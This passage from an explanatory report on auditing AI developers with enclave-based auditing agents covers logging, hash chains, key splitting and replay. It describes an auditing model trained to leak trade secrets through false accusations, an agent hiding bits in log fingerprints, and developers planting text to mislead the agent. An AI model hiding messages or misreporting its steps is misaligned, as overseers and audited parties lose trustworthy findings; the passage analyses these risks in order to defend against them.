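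A second check with the same accuracy and fully independent errors would leave about nine correct findings and 2.5 wrong ones. A check that tends to make the same mistakes as the first agent would remove fewer errors. Human review might also help. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), untrained people caught about 80% of a face recognition system's false matches at its strictest setting. A similar rate here would leave about ten wrong findings, roughly as many as the correct ones, though judging an investigation of a codebase is surely harder than comparing two faces.

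Findings are much more reliable when the overseer has good reason for suspicion. If half of the 1,000 cases involved real violations, the same 95% and 5% rates would give 475 right findings and 25 wrong ones. Tarn's regulator could therefore argue that its finding is more reliable than one from a routine sweep. The arbiter would need to see the grounds for that suspicion and check that they hadn't been included in the agent's instructions.

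### False findings that leak secrets

A reader of one proposal for enclave audits pointed out that a false accusation can carry a secret message. The overseer may prefer to run the agent on a private model, because a developer could practise deceiving its own copy of a publicly available one. But the developer cannot check what a private model has been trained to do. The overseer could train it to look for a valuable technique in Tarn's code, accuse Tarn of a violation if it finds the technique, and otherwise report no violation. Tarn would win its appeal, but the overseer would already have learned from the accusation that Tarn's code contains the technique.

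Suppose Tarn is innocent, but the overseer thinks there is an even chance that it uses the technique. Suppose also that honest mistakes would cause a false accusation 5% of the time anyway. An accusation raises the overseer's estimate to about 95%. If the report is clean, the overseer learns that Tarn does not use the technique. Overturning the finding does not undo either inference.

Limits on output keep the leak small. Rowstron's agent can give only four replies, each carrying at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits. That is far too little to copy a model, but one bit can answer a yes-or-no question about a trade secret.

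The log might show the agent searching files unrelated to the hospital records. But if the technique appeared in files that the agent had to read anyway, its recorded steps could look normal. The same reader suggested using five models from five companies in five countries and releasing only what a majority agreed on, so that three would have to collude to send a message. That would also filter out honest mistakes that most of the models don't share.

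## What must be recorded, and how can later changes be detected?

An arbiter can catch a misread file or a biased instruction only if the log contains it. The log must therefore record what the agent was given, what it did and what it concluded, in a form that nobody can change without detection. Cryptography can provide that protection with little overhead, but it cannot restore information that was never logged.

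### What the log should contain

No single source gives the whole list below. It combines requirements from several of them and applies them to Tarn.

| Record | What the arbiter could check |
|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, including the legal standard | Whether the wording assumed that Tarn was guilty |
| The exact model version and its sampling settings, which control how randomly it chooses words | Whether the agreed model ran, and how to set up a replay |
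| Fingerprints of all the material both sides offered | Which files the agent could have opened but didn't |
| Every tool call, with its arguments and full result | Whether the agent read all of the blocklist or only the start |
| The exact text that reached the model | Whether software removed or cut anything first |
| Written reasoning | Why the agent took the blocklist for training data |
| Abandoned lines of inquiry, failed calls and retries | Whether the agent suspected a blocklist and dropped the idea |
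| Evidence in the developer's favour | Whether the finding ignored the filter's documentation |
| Every run started, and every verdict | Whether an earlier run cleared Tarn |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether an agent followed the rule, however many events the log contains. One of their examples is a database query logged without its arguments or the data it returned. In another, a policy check blocks an agent's email, a person approves a second version, and the agent sends it. If the log omits the blocked attempt, a reader can't tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the policy. The same problem would arise if an auditing agent cleared Tarn, hit an error and accused Tarn on the retry, and the log omitted the first result.

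Financial auditors already work under rules like these. PCAOB's *AS 1215* is the documentation standard for auditors of US listed companies, and an amended version takes effect on December 15, 2026. The audit file must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what the first auditor did, found and concluded. It must also include significant information that contradicts the conclusion. Auditors have up to 14 days after releasing the report to assemble the file. After that, they may not delete anything, and anyone who adds something must give a name, a date and a reason.

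A full log would contain any contrary evidence that the agent read, but the arbiter might have to find it among a thousand tool results. The same standard requires a document that identifies all significant findings and issues. An auditing agent could likewise end each audit with a list of any evidence it found against its own conclusion, with links to the relevant log entries. An enclave could also seal the log immediately, with no 14-day gap.

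The text that reaches a model can differ from the file on disk. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes separate fingerprints for the original document, the cleaned version, the complete input to the model and the output, plus a report of anything suspicious the cleaning software found. If the software removed a hidden label from the start of Tarn's blocklist, the first two fingerprints would differ, and the arbiter would know to compare the original with the cleaned version.

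The log of one run cannot show whether earlier runs cleared the developer. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with AI research agents, which might report only their best result. Its protocol registers the model, budget and selection rules before a run starts, and counts every run that starts, including incomplete ones. In a formal audit, an independent authority would deposit the records elsewhere before the run, which would expose missing runs and substituted models. The paper's audits were local tests without such an authority.

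Sources disagree about whether to log a model's written reasoning. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) leave it out of their logging system. They argue that reasoning varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a model provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Rowstron's design includes the agent's reasons. For a disputed finding, Rowstron's choice seems better, because a misreading may be visible nowhere else and encryption reduces the privacy problem. An arbiter would still have to ask whether the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and the parties would need a model whose terms allow logging.

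Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. But *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. An auditing agent may not count as high-risk anyway.

### The Agentic Witnessing protocol

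Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing protocol is the most detailed published design for recording this kind of audit. With Tarn as the developer, it would work as follows.

1. Tarn's software signs a ticket for the session. The ticket contains a random number for one-time use, the time, Tarn's public key, and limits on the number of questions (40, for example) and on the agent's requests per question (50, for example).
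2. Tarn starts the agent in the enclave. The agent creates a new pair of keys, and the enclave produces an attestation that covers the agent's code, its public key and the ticket.
3. Tarn's software hashes every file, lists the fingerprints beside the filenames, and hashes the list. The result is the corpus fingerprint. Tarn signs it and sends it to the agent with the list, before the agent has asked for anything.
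4. Both sides compute the first link of the hash chain, *H*₀ = H(corpus fingerprint ‖ ticket), where ‖ means joining two pieces of data together.
5. The regulator's software asks a true-or-false question. To answer it, the agent lists files, reads them or searches them. After each request *q*ᵢ and result *a*ᵢ, both sides compute *H*ᵢ = H(*H*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *q*ᵢ ‖ *a*ᵢ). Each keeps its own copy of the chain and sends a signature on the latest fingerprint with every message, so any difference shows at once.
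6. When a file arrives, the agent hashes it and compares the result with the fingerprint sent alongside and the one in the original list. If either differs, the agent aborts the audit.
7. The agent answers true, false, unsure or error. Tarn signs the answer together with the current fingerprint, to acknowledge that it showed this evidence and that the agent reached this conclusion. The agent then signs Tarn's signature and the question, which gives the regulator a certificate.
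8. At the end, the agent writes the full log, with the questions, the requests and results, its reasons and a short summary for each question. It encrypts the log so that only Tarn can open it, and both sides receive a copy.

Tarn cannot swap files during the audit, and hiding a file from search results would also be risky. If the agent later read that file and saw that an earlier search should have returned it, the agent could stop the audit.

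The protocol has gaps that matter in a dispute. The chain covers requests, results and answers, but the agent's reasons appear only in the final log. An enclave could close this gap by adding a commitment to each piece of reasoning to the chain as the agent writes it, which would make later changes detectable without showing Tarn the text. Tarn also learns each answer before signing it, so it could refuse to sign a damaging one and leave the regulator without a certificate. The audit agreement would have to specify what a refusal means.

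Rowstron's prototype tested the procedure but not its protection. It emulated the enclave and its attestation, and it sent the data the agent read to an outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Rowstron calls using an outside model a significant compromise, made because small models that fit inside an enclave gave worse results. It also weakens the record of the model version, because attestation of the agent's software wouldn't cover a model running elsewhere. The log could contain only what the provider reported about that model.

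### The 80-bit limit

Rowstron's 80-bit limit (40 answers of log₂ 4 = 2 bits each) keeps a regulator from copying out a long secret bit by bit. Without it, the regulator could learn a 256-bit secret key in 256 questions by asking whether each bit in turn is 1.

The limit applies to each session, so four sessions could carry up to 320 bits. Tarn would need to count sessions as well as questions. The time an answer takes could also reveal information. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not build this.

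Opening the log reveals far more than the limit allows because the log contains the files themselves. A single 100-kilobyte file holds 800,000 bits, which is 10,000 times the limit for a whole session. The limit therefore protects Tarn only while the log stays sealed. Once an arbiter opens it, protection depends on who reads it and what they may repeat.

### A chain worked by hand

Real hashes are too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy one. Each log entry is a number. Its fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the entry and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The chain starts at 30.

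| Entry | What the agent recorded | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 files in a folder | 7 × 30 + 41 = 251 | 51 |
| 2 | 40 telltale entries in one of the files | 7 × 51 + 40 = 397 | 97 |
| 3 | 6 jobs that loaded the file, all for the filter | 7 × 97 + 6 = 685 | 85 |

Suppose someone who wants to help Tarn edits the second entry from 40 to 4. The calculation now gives 7 × 51 + 4 = 361, so the fingerprint should be 61, but the log has 97. If the editor changes it to 61, the third fingerprint should be 33 instead of 85. Changing that too makes the whole log consistent, but anyone who kept a note of the original 85 will notice that the log now ends in 33. If the two sides signed each fingerprint, the editor would also need their keys to sign the new ones.

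The toy hash is easy to defeat, since changing the third entry from 6 to 58 would bring the last fingerprint back to 85. With a real hash, finding a replacement entry that restores the fingerprint is infeasible.

Now suppose someone who wants to hurt Tarn **deletes the last entry**, the one that clears Tarn. The log then ends at 97, both remaining calculations are correct, and any signatures on them are still valid, so it looks like the log of a slightly shorter audit.

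Finally, whoever controls the recording software and its signing key could **keep two versions** of the log. One is the log above, and the other records 0 filter jobs in the third entry, so its last fingerprint is 7 × 97 + 0 = 679, or 79. They could then show Tarn the version ending in 85 and the regulator the one ending in 79. Each version passes every check on its own, so Tarn and the regulator can detect the difference only by comparing their last fingerprints.

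Bindschaedler and colleagues tried the same attacks on a log of 10,000 synthetic events. With the chain alone, they detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions they tested, missing only those at the final event, but detected none of the ten attempts to keep two versions. Adding a fingerprint for each batch of 100 events let them detect changes to the final event, and publishing these fingerprints on a public blockchain let them detect all ten second versions. An intruder who takes over the machine could still delete the end of the log and its batch fingerprint undetected, unless a copy exists elsewhere.

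### Keeping copies and fingerprints elsewhere

The parties to an audit could keep fingerprints on a blockchain, but they may not need one. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is worthwhile when the two sides have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. Otherwise, a timestamping service or a public log may be simpler and cheaper. Tarn and its regulator would have to agree on an arbiter anyway, so the arbiter could receive the fingerprints as the audit proceeds. Rowstron's certificates already do part of this job, because each one contains Tarn's signature on the chain as it stood at that answer.

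A public log needs the same protection against conflicting versions. *Fortress* (2026) describes a split-view attack, in which a server shows different participants inconsistent versions of its data. The usual defence is a bulletin board that everyone can read, or a system in which participants share the fingerprints they receive. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) analyses the second approach for the public logs of website certificates and finds that sharing signed fingerprints with an honest outside monitor is enough for it to detect two versions of one log.

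Recording events and publishing their fingerprints takes little time, storage or money. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. They estimate that publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The busiest of Rowstron's 21 audits with the correct paper made 1,046 requests in 84 minutes. Publishing a fingerprint after every request would cost about $2.40 on the secondary blockchain.

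In principle, an agent could leak information through the published fingerprints. It could keep rewording an entry until its fingerprint began with ten chosen bits, which takes about a thousand tries. Software that both sides have inspected could prevent this by adding a random number to each entry after the agent finishes writing it.

A fingerprint stored outside the enclave cannot recover a lost log. Tarn runs the machines and can see which files the agent requests, so it could cut the power when the search became awkward and erase anything still in the enclave's memory. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) built a logging system that issues a signed receipt for each record. The receipt gives the record's place in the sequence and whether the computer had confirmed saving it to disk. A regulator that holds a receipt can demand the matching record.

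Waiting for that confirmation raised the median time Beshane measured from 141.9 microseconds to 16.0 milliseconds, with four threads of one program running at once. Even the longer time would add only about 17 seconds to the 84-minute audit, so an auditing agent can wait for confirmation before each new step. The receipts do not stop an operator from restoring an older copy of the whole log, keeping two versions, or suppressing records before the system seals a batch. Preventing those still requires an outside witness. Tarn could also destroy its disks, so the regulator or arbiter should hold an encrypted copy of the log.

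### What a valid chain cannot show

Logging software can leave something out before it computes any fingerprint. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that no cryptographic check on the log alone can rule this out. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent takes two permitted actions and its software logs both. In the second, the agent also takes a forbidden action, which the software omits. The two logs are identical, so the signatures, the chain and any fingerprints stored externally pass verification in both cases.

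This makes some claims easier to settle than others. If Tarn says that the agent never opened the blocklist's documentation, one authentic entry showing that it did would refute this. The absence of such an entry supports Tarn's claim only if the log is complete.

Software also omits events from its records without anyone intending to deceive. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with one model. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. The paper also found that none of the 16 agent frameworks it examined kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

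Comparing an agent's records with a second log, kept outside the agent's software, revealed alterations much better than careful reading did. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one AI reader noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Panels of human readers noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. On one set of runs, comparison with the second log revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

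Rowstron's protocol already has a second record of requests and results, because Tarn's file server keeps its own copy of the chain. But if the model runs inside the enclave, nobody outside sees the messages between it and the rest of the agent. A separate recorder in the enclave would help if both sides had inspected it and every message had to pass through it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest something similar for tool calls but have not built it.

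Even a complete record of the audit doesn't show whether Tarn withheld material. Tarn computes the corpus fingerprint itself, so it could leave out an entire storage system, and every later check would still pass because the fingerprint covers only what Tarn offered. To find omitted material, the regulator would need records that Tarn doesn't control, such as a cloud company's storage bills.

A valid chain also does not guarantee that an entry is true. If Tarn forged a job record before the audit, the log would contain an exact copy of the forgery. The chain would also preserve an agent's statement that it had checked a file when it had not.

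All of this also depends on the enclave's hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) and Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describe a 2025 demonstration that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from an enclave by attaching a device to the server's memory. Data centre guards normally make such access difficult, but here they work for Tarn. If Tarn extracted the enclave's signing keys, it could sign false entries that looked genuine. Fingerprints the arbiter had already received would still protect the earlier part of the log, but nothing the enclave signed afterwards would be reliable.

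## Who should hold the keys, and what should open the log?

After the enclave seals the log, Tarn, the regulator and the arbiter can each keep an encrypted copy, so nobody can destroy it by wiping a single disk. But whoever controls the decryption key can still block a legitimate opening, read the log before there is any dispute, or make every copy unreadable by destroying the key. The table compares five ways to hold the key.

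| Who holds the key | Who can block opening | Who can open it too early | Who can destroy the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| The overseer | The overseer | The overseer | The overseer |
| One escrow agent | The agent | The agent, or anyone who bribes, hacks or legally compels it | The agent |
| Any three of five holders | Three who refuse | Three who collude | Three who lose or delete their shares |
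| The enclave | Whoever runs the machine | Nobody, unless the hardware or the agreed code fails | Whoever runs the machine |

For most commercial audits, the best choice is probably five neutral holders, any three of whom can open the log.

### Keys in one place

Rowstron gives the key to the developer so that the developer can show the log to a court if necessary. The agent keeps nothing after the session. This suits a wrongly accused developer. If the log shows that the agent mistook the blocklist for training data, Tarn can open it the same day without asking permission.

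A guilty Tarn would stay silent, and the regulator would have to defend its fine with a one-sentence finding and a file it couldn't read. The audit agreement could say that a finding stands if the developer refuses to open the log, which would remove most of the benefit of silence. But this rule wouldn't help when the agent wrongly clears a developer, because a cleared developer has no reason to dispute the finding.

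The signed record, one of Rowstron's main defences, is supposed to deter developers from planting instructions in their files. It is a weaker deterrent because the developer keeps the files, the private record of messages and the key to the log. If a court ordered the developer to produce them, it could reply that it had lost the key, leaving the regulator with only fingerprints.

Rowstron's design also assumes that only the developer has secrets in the log. In the invented case, the log would contain entries from the regulator's secret list, and Tarn could read them as soon as the audit ended.

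If the regulator held the key instead, it could read Tarn's files whenever it liked, defeating the purpose of the 80-bit limit on answers. It could also deliberately lose a log that embarrassed it. A single escrow agent, such as a law firm, has less reason to cheat, but a break-in could expose every log it guards, and losing the password could end every appeal.

The auditor-in-a-box design has no human key holders. Its builders suggest it for AI companies that want to check customers' conversations for misuse without being able to read them freely. The company stores the conversations encrypted, and only an enclave running code that both sides have signed can decrypt them.

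An audit log could work the same way, with code that releases it only to an arbiter who presents a signed order. No employee could leak the key or change their mind. But if the code had a bug, or the arbiter's organisation closed, both sides would have to sign a replacement, and a side that wanted the log to stay sealed could refuse. The hardware, which may be in a building that belongs to Tarn, would also have to stay secure for as long as the log existed.

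### Splitting the key

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to split a key among several holders so that any large enough group can use it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. In the paper's opening puzzle, eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

Shamir's method uses a curve instead. Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. To require three holders, a computer picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each holder one point on it. Any three holders can work out the parabola and find the secret where it crosses the axis.

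The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number. In this small example the prime is 31, the secret is 20, and the parabola is 20 + 4*x* + 2*x*². For the third holder, *x* is 3, so the parabola gives 20 + 12 + 18 = 50, and the share is the remainder, 19.

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 26 | 5 | 19 | 6 | 28 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 recover the secret by calculating 3 × 26 − 3 × 5 + 19 = 82, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 31. Other trios use different multipliers. If only holders 1 and 2 collude, they can calculate only 3 × 26 − 3 × 5 = 63, which leaves a remainder of 1. They know that the secret is 1 plus the third holder's share, but that share could be any number from 0 to 30, so every possible secret is still equally likely.

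If the third holder submitted 18 instead of 19, the answer would come out as 19, and nobody could tell who had lied. The enclave could prevent this by publishing a commitment to each share when it creates the key. It would then send out the shares and erase the original.

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. With one holder, the chance of an early opening is 5%. With five holders and a threshold of three, at least three must be corrupt, which has a probability of

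10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.00116, or about 0.12%.

The same sum gives the risk of losing access if each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable, because the log stays shut only if at least three holders are unavailable. The table applies the same assumptions to other thresholds.

| Holders needed | Chance of early opening | Chance of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
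| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | Below 0.0001% | 22.6% |

Requiring every key holder to take part is risky because one lost key can make the record unreadable. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an election in which all three trustees had to help decrypt the result. One of them irretrievably lost a key, so the association voided the election, started a new one and adopted a threshold of two out of three (IACR, 2025). Losing a key to the Tarn log would be harder to recover from, because nobody can recreate the agent's original nine hours there.

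It is safer for all five holders to be neutral than to give Tarn and the regulator one share each. If they each held a share, the regulator would need to corrupt only two of the three neutral holders to open the log early. The probability of that is 0.7%, about six times higher than with five neutral holders. Tarn would likewise need only two of the three to block an opening.

### Why holders may fail together

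The 0.12% figure is too low if one cause can affect several holders. For example, if there is also a 1% chance that a single software flaw exposes all five shares, the risk of early opening rises to about 1.1%.

Ronin, a blockchain network built for the game Axie Infinity, required five of its nine validators to approve each withdrawal. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, controlled four of the nine. In November 2021, a fifth validator's owner let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf during a busy period. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so an attacker who broke into Sky Mavis could get all five signatures. If each validator had instead carried an independent 5% risk of being corrupt, the chance of five being corrupt would have been about 1 in 30,000.

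Fortune (2022) reported that nobody noticed the theft for nearly a week, until a user could not withdraw money. Sky Mavis then said it would require eight of nine validators to approve a withdrawal. That makes theft harder, but any two missing validators could stop all withdrawals. If each validator independently has a 5% chance of being unavailable, the chance that at least two are missing is about 7%.

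Key holders can also become unavailable at the same time. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, guards a master key for the domain name system. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), activating the device that uses this key requires at least three of seven smart cards. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the people who provide access live around the world by design, to reduce risk. That made it harder to bring them together during the pandemic. Davies (2020) wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that the organisers were not highly confident of reaching their normal quorum.

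Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four representatives sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who acted in their place. Damas, one of the representatives, had expected staff, possibly with a locksmith, to force the boxes open. Either way, a few employees in one building could do what normally took people from several countries. An audit agreement also needs an emergency procedure, but it should be about as hard to abuse as the ordinary one, since an attacker will choose the easier route.

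The parties can reduce these risks by choosing holders with different employers, countries and software, and by requiring each holder to disclose anyone who can act for them. Shamir also recommends replacing the shares often, using a new curve that hides the same secret. Shares from different curves can't be combined, so a thief who steals two this year and one next year can't open the log.

### Making refusals visible

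A key holder can ignore a request more easily if few people know that the log exists. American courts have this problem with surveillance orders. Judges seal many of these orders temporarily and then forget them, so the seals become permanent in practice. To ask to see an order, a member of the public would first have to learn that it exists.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system to fix this. When a judge issues an order, the court posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with at least the date the seal expires. The investigating agency posts a commitment to its request for data, and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order. The company that supplies the data does the same for its response. Anyone can later ask the judge to open the order. The judge either reveals it, along with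 the random number used in the commitment, or refuses and may give a reason. Everyone can see if an order stays sealed past its expiry date.

The system also lets someone prove that they know the contents of a commitment and could therefore open it. The proof is 287 bytes, and anyone can check it in a few milliseconds. Each holder of a share in Tarn's log could produce one every year. If a holder had lost their share, the others would find out while there was still time to replace it.

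If an agency and a company agree to post nothing to the ledger, outsiders won't be able to tell, so Frankle and colleagues rely on judges to check for the proper records when the evidence reaches court. A court could similarly disregard an audit finding if nobody had published a commitment to its log. Even the existence of a record can be sensitive. In a quiet district, a commitment posted by a particular judge might warn a criminal gang, so the design lets a higher court post it instead. Similarly, a regulator could post commitments for its audits without naming the developers.

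### Calling the arbiter only when needed

People who exchange valuable things over a network face a similar problem, because whoever sends first may get nothing back. Cryptographers have developed optimistic fair-exchange protocols, which use a trusted third party but involve it only when an exchange goes wrong. In a typical version, each side first sends the other its item in a form that only the third party can decrypt, with a proof that the right item is inside. They then exchange the items directly. If one side stops halfway, the other takes the encrypted item it received to the third party, who decrypts it.

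The same idea could fix a weakness in Rowstron's protocol. Tarn sees each answer before signing for it, and so can refuse to sign a damaging one. A revised exchange could have three steps.

1. The enclave encrypts the answer so that only the arbiter can open it, and sends a copy to each side.
2. Tarn sends the regulator a signed receipt for the encrypted answer, without knowing what it says.
3. The enclave releases the answer to both sides.

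If Tarn cuts the connection after the second step, the regulator can take the receipt and the encrypted answer to the arbiter. The arbiter would need to open only the answer, so the rest of the log could stay sealed. Tarn can still refuse to sign, but it must do so before it knows whether the answer helps or hurts it.

### A draft opening rule

The checklist below draws on these cases, but no single source proposes it. The time limits are only illustrations.

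1. **Who may ask?** Either Tarn or the regulator. The regulator needs this right because it may later suspect that planted text produced a clean finding. Others, such as the hospital whose records were stolen, can ask the arbiter to act.
2. **How much doubt is enough?** Tarn must offer a specific explanation that the log could confirm or refute, such as the blocklist. It doesn't have to show that the explanation is probably right, because the evidence for that is in the log. If Tarn has no idea what caused the finding, the arbiter first reads the entries that the agent cited and tells Tarn what it needs to address.
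3. **What is the deadline?** Tarn has 30 days to object, and any penalty waits until the dispute is over. The key holders have ten days to respond to an order. The arbiter can allow a late objection if Tarn could not have found its evidence sooner.
4. **How much opens?** The arbiter starts with the agent's instructions and the entries it cited, then opens related files if necessary, and opens the whole log only as a last resort.
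5. **Who pays?** The side that asks pays a deposit, and gets it back if the finding changes or the request was reasonable. A public list of requests and results would expose anyone who kept asking in order to learn secrets.
6. **What follows a refusal?** If Tarn obstructs the opening, the finding stands. If the regulator does, the finding falls. A neutral holder who refuses must publish a reason, and the parties can replace a holder who gives none. If too many shares are lost and neither side is to blame, the regulator must run a new audit before it can impose a penalty.

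Opening only part of the log requires separate keys for its parts. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for a network of auditors who check AI systems' reasoning. Each reasoning step has its own key, and an auditor receives only the keys to the assigned step and the steps that lead directly into it. One of Rowstron's longer audits had 1,046 requests. Giving each request its own key and splitting every key among five holders would create 5,230 shares, which would take up only about 170 kilobytes.

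However, a few entries read alone can mislead an arbiter. The agent's description of the blocklist may look convincing until someone opens the documentation beside it, so either side should be able to ask for more entries. Even so, most disputes should end at the first stage.

Huang and colleagues also offer a way to discourage refusals. Their auditors commit to a vote before revealing it, and anyone who fails to reveal it loses the money staked on that round. Holders of key shares could put down a similar deposit, although a large developer might reimburse them if they lost it.

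### The objection to key escrow

Governments have often asked for a way to read encrypted communications. In 1993, for example, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device whose keys two federal agencies would have held. Cryptographers have objected that a store of spare keys gives attackers a target. The same objection applies to sealed logs, since each one contains both sides' secrets. If the same five people held key shares for every audited developer's logs, foreign intelligence services would have reason to target those five.

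A sealed log is easier to protect than a system that gives police access to everyone's messages. Police want to read messages quickly and without the suspect knowing, so the keys have to be readily available. Both sides of an audit know the log exists, and opening it can take days and follow a public request. A key to someone's phone may also expose future messages, while a log's key exposes only what was recorded before the enclave sealed it. The enclave can also create a new key for each log, so a stolen key exposes only one investigation.

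The parties can make theft harder still. Different developers could have different panels of holders. The holders could keep their shares but no copy of the encrypted log, so a thief would have to rob three of them and someone who had the log. For very sensitive files, the log could contain only a fingerprint and the passages that the agent relied on, and Tarn would keep the rest. Tarn might then destroy the originals, so the agreement would have to treat a missing file as a refusal.

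These measures may satisfy a company that worries about its competitors, but a well-funded foreign government could attack several holders at once. A company whose files would interest such a government might reasonably prefer an audit that people carry out on its premises.

### Keeping and deleting the log

The parties should delete the log once nobody can need it, so that it can't leak. They probably can't erase every copy, since some may survive in forgotten backups, but the holders can make every copy unreadable by destroying their shares of the key. If decryption requires three of five shares, destroying any three is enough.

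Nobody can prove that they have deleted a number, though. Shamir points out that a share is gone only when even its holder can no longer access it. If each of the five holders has an independent 5% chance of secretly keeping a copy, the chance that at least three do is again about 0.12%. A thief who has the encrypted file could also store it until someone finds a way to break the encryption. The commitment will stay on the public ledger permanently, but Frankle and colleagues note that some types of commitment reveal nothing even to an attacker with unlimited computing power.

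The ledger could show a deletion date from the start. That date could be the end of the objection period or, if someone objects to the finding, the end of the last appeal. The holders should warn both sides before destroying their key shares, and should postpone the deletion while a dispute is open.

It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs from clean findings. A whistleblower might say years later that Tarn had fooled the agent, which is a reason to keep those logs longer. But that would mean storing innocent developers' secrets the longest. A compromise would be to keep every clean log for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and extend it only if the regulator gives the arbiter a specific reason.

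Once the log is deleted, nobody can check how the agent reached its finding, so the regulator should not be able to use that finding against Tarn in a later case, for example to justify a larger fine for a second offence. If the regulator wants to keep that option, it should have to ask for the log to be kept and pay to store it.

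## How can an arbiter test a finding once the log is open?

The arbiter needs to know whether the log is authentic, whether the evidence in it supports the finding, and whether another competent investigation would agree. A finding can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, an authentic log may record an agent misreading a file.

| Question | What the arbiter would check | What it could show about Tarn |
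|---|---|---|
| Is the log authentic? | The published commitment, the hash chain, the attestation and a replay of the model's outputs | Whether the agreed model really wrote the accusation |
| Does the evidence support the finding? | The files the agent cited, and the records around them | Whether the file was a blocklist, and which jobs loaded it |
| Would another competent investigation agree? | New runs, other models and human experts | Whether the accusation depended on one run or one model |

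Taking the questions in this order makes sense because the later ones take more work to answer. If the cited file is plainly a blocklist and only the filter ever loaded it, the arbiter can strike out the finding without rerunning anything.

### What a replay can show

*NovaFabric* distinguishes replay that runs a live model again from replay that reconstructs a recorded run from sealed data. In one mode, the software supplies the stored model responses, so the result is the same every time. An arbiter could use this mode to follow the agent through its nine hours at Tarn. It would not show whether the model would give those responses again, because the model doesn't run.

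*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tools. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, and a different result may come from the agent or from changed data. In a controlled replay, the data are frozen. A stored list of tool results isn't enough for a controlled replay, because the agent may open something it didn't open on the first run, such as the blocklist's documentation. The arbiter would need Tarn's original files, which is a reason to make Tarn keep them until the dispute is over.

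### Why the same model can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses. At temperature 0 it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer.

In practice, rerunning a model at temperature 0 often doesn't reproduce the same output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that asking a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

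The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 + 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it adds 4 + 4 first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests it is handling at once, so other people's requests can change an answer. *IMMACULATE* (2026) points out that one different token can then change all the later text. An auditing agent might then search a different folder.

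An arbiter therefore can't infer forgery just because a replay differs from the log. Thinking Machines fixed the problem by making the order of additions independent of the number of requests, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. A test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a similar fix in SGLang, a program for running language models. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a throughput drop of up to 52% for the same program. At LMSYS's average, Tarn's nine-hour audit would take about 12 hours, which seems a reasonable delay for a record that someone can check.

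An enclave that runs only one audit also has no outside traffic to interfere with it. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports bit-for-bit identical results from repeated runs with the same chip model, software, number format and division of work between chips. The audit agreement should specify all four.

### Replaying encrypted records with EigenAI

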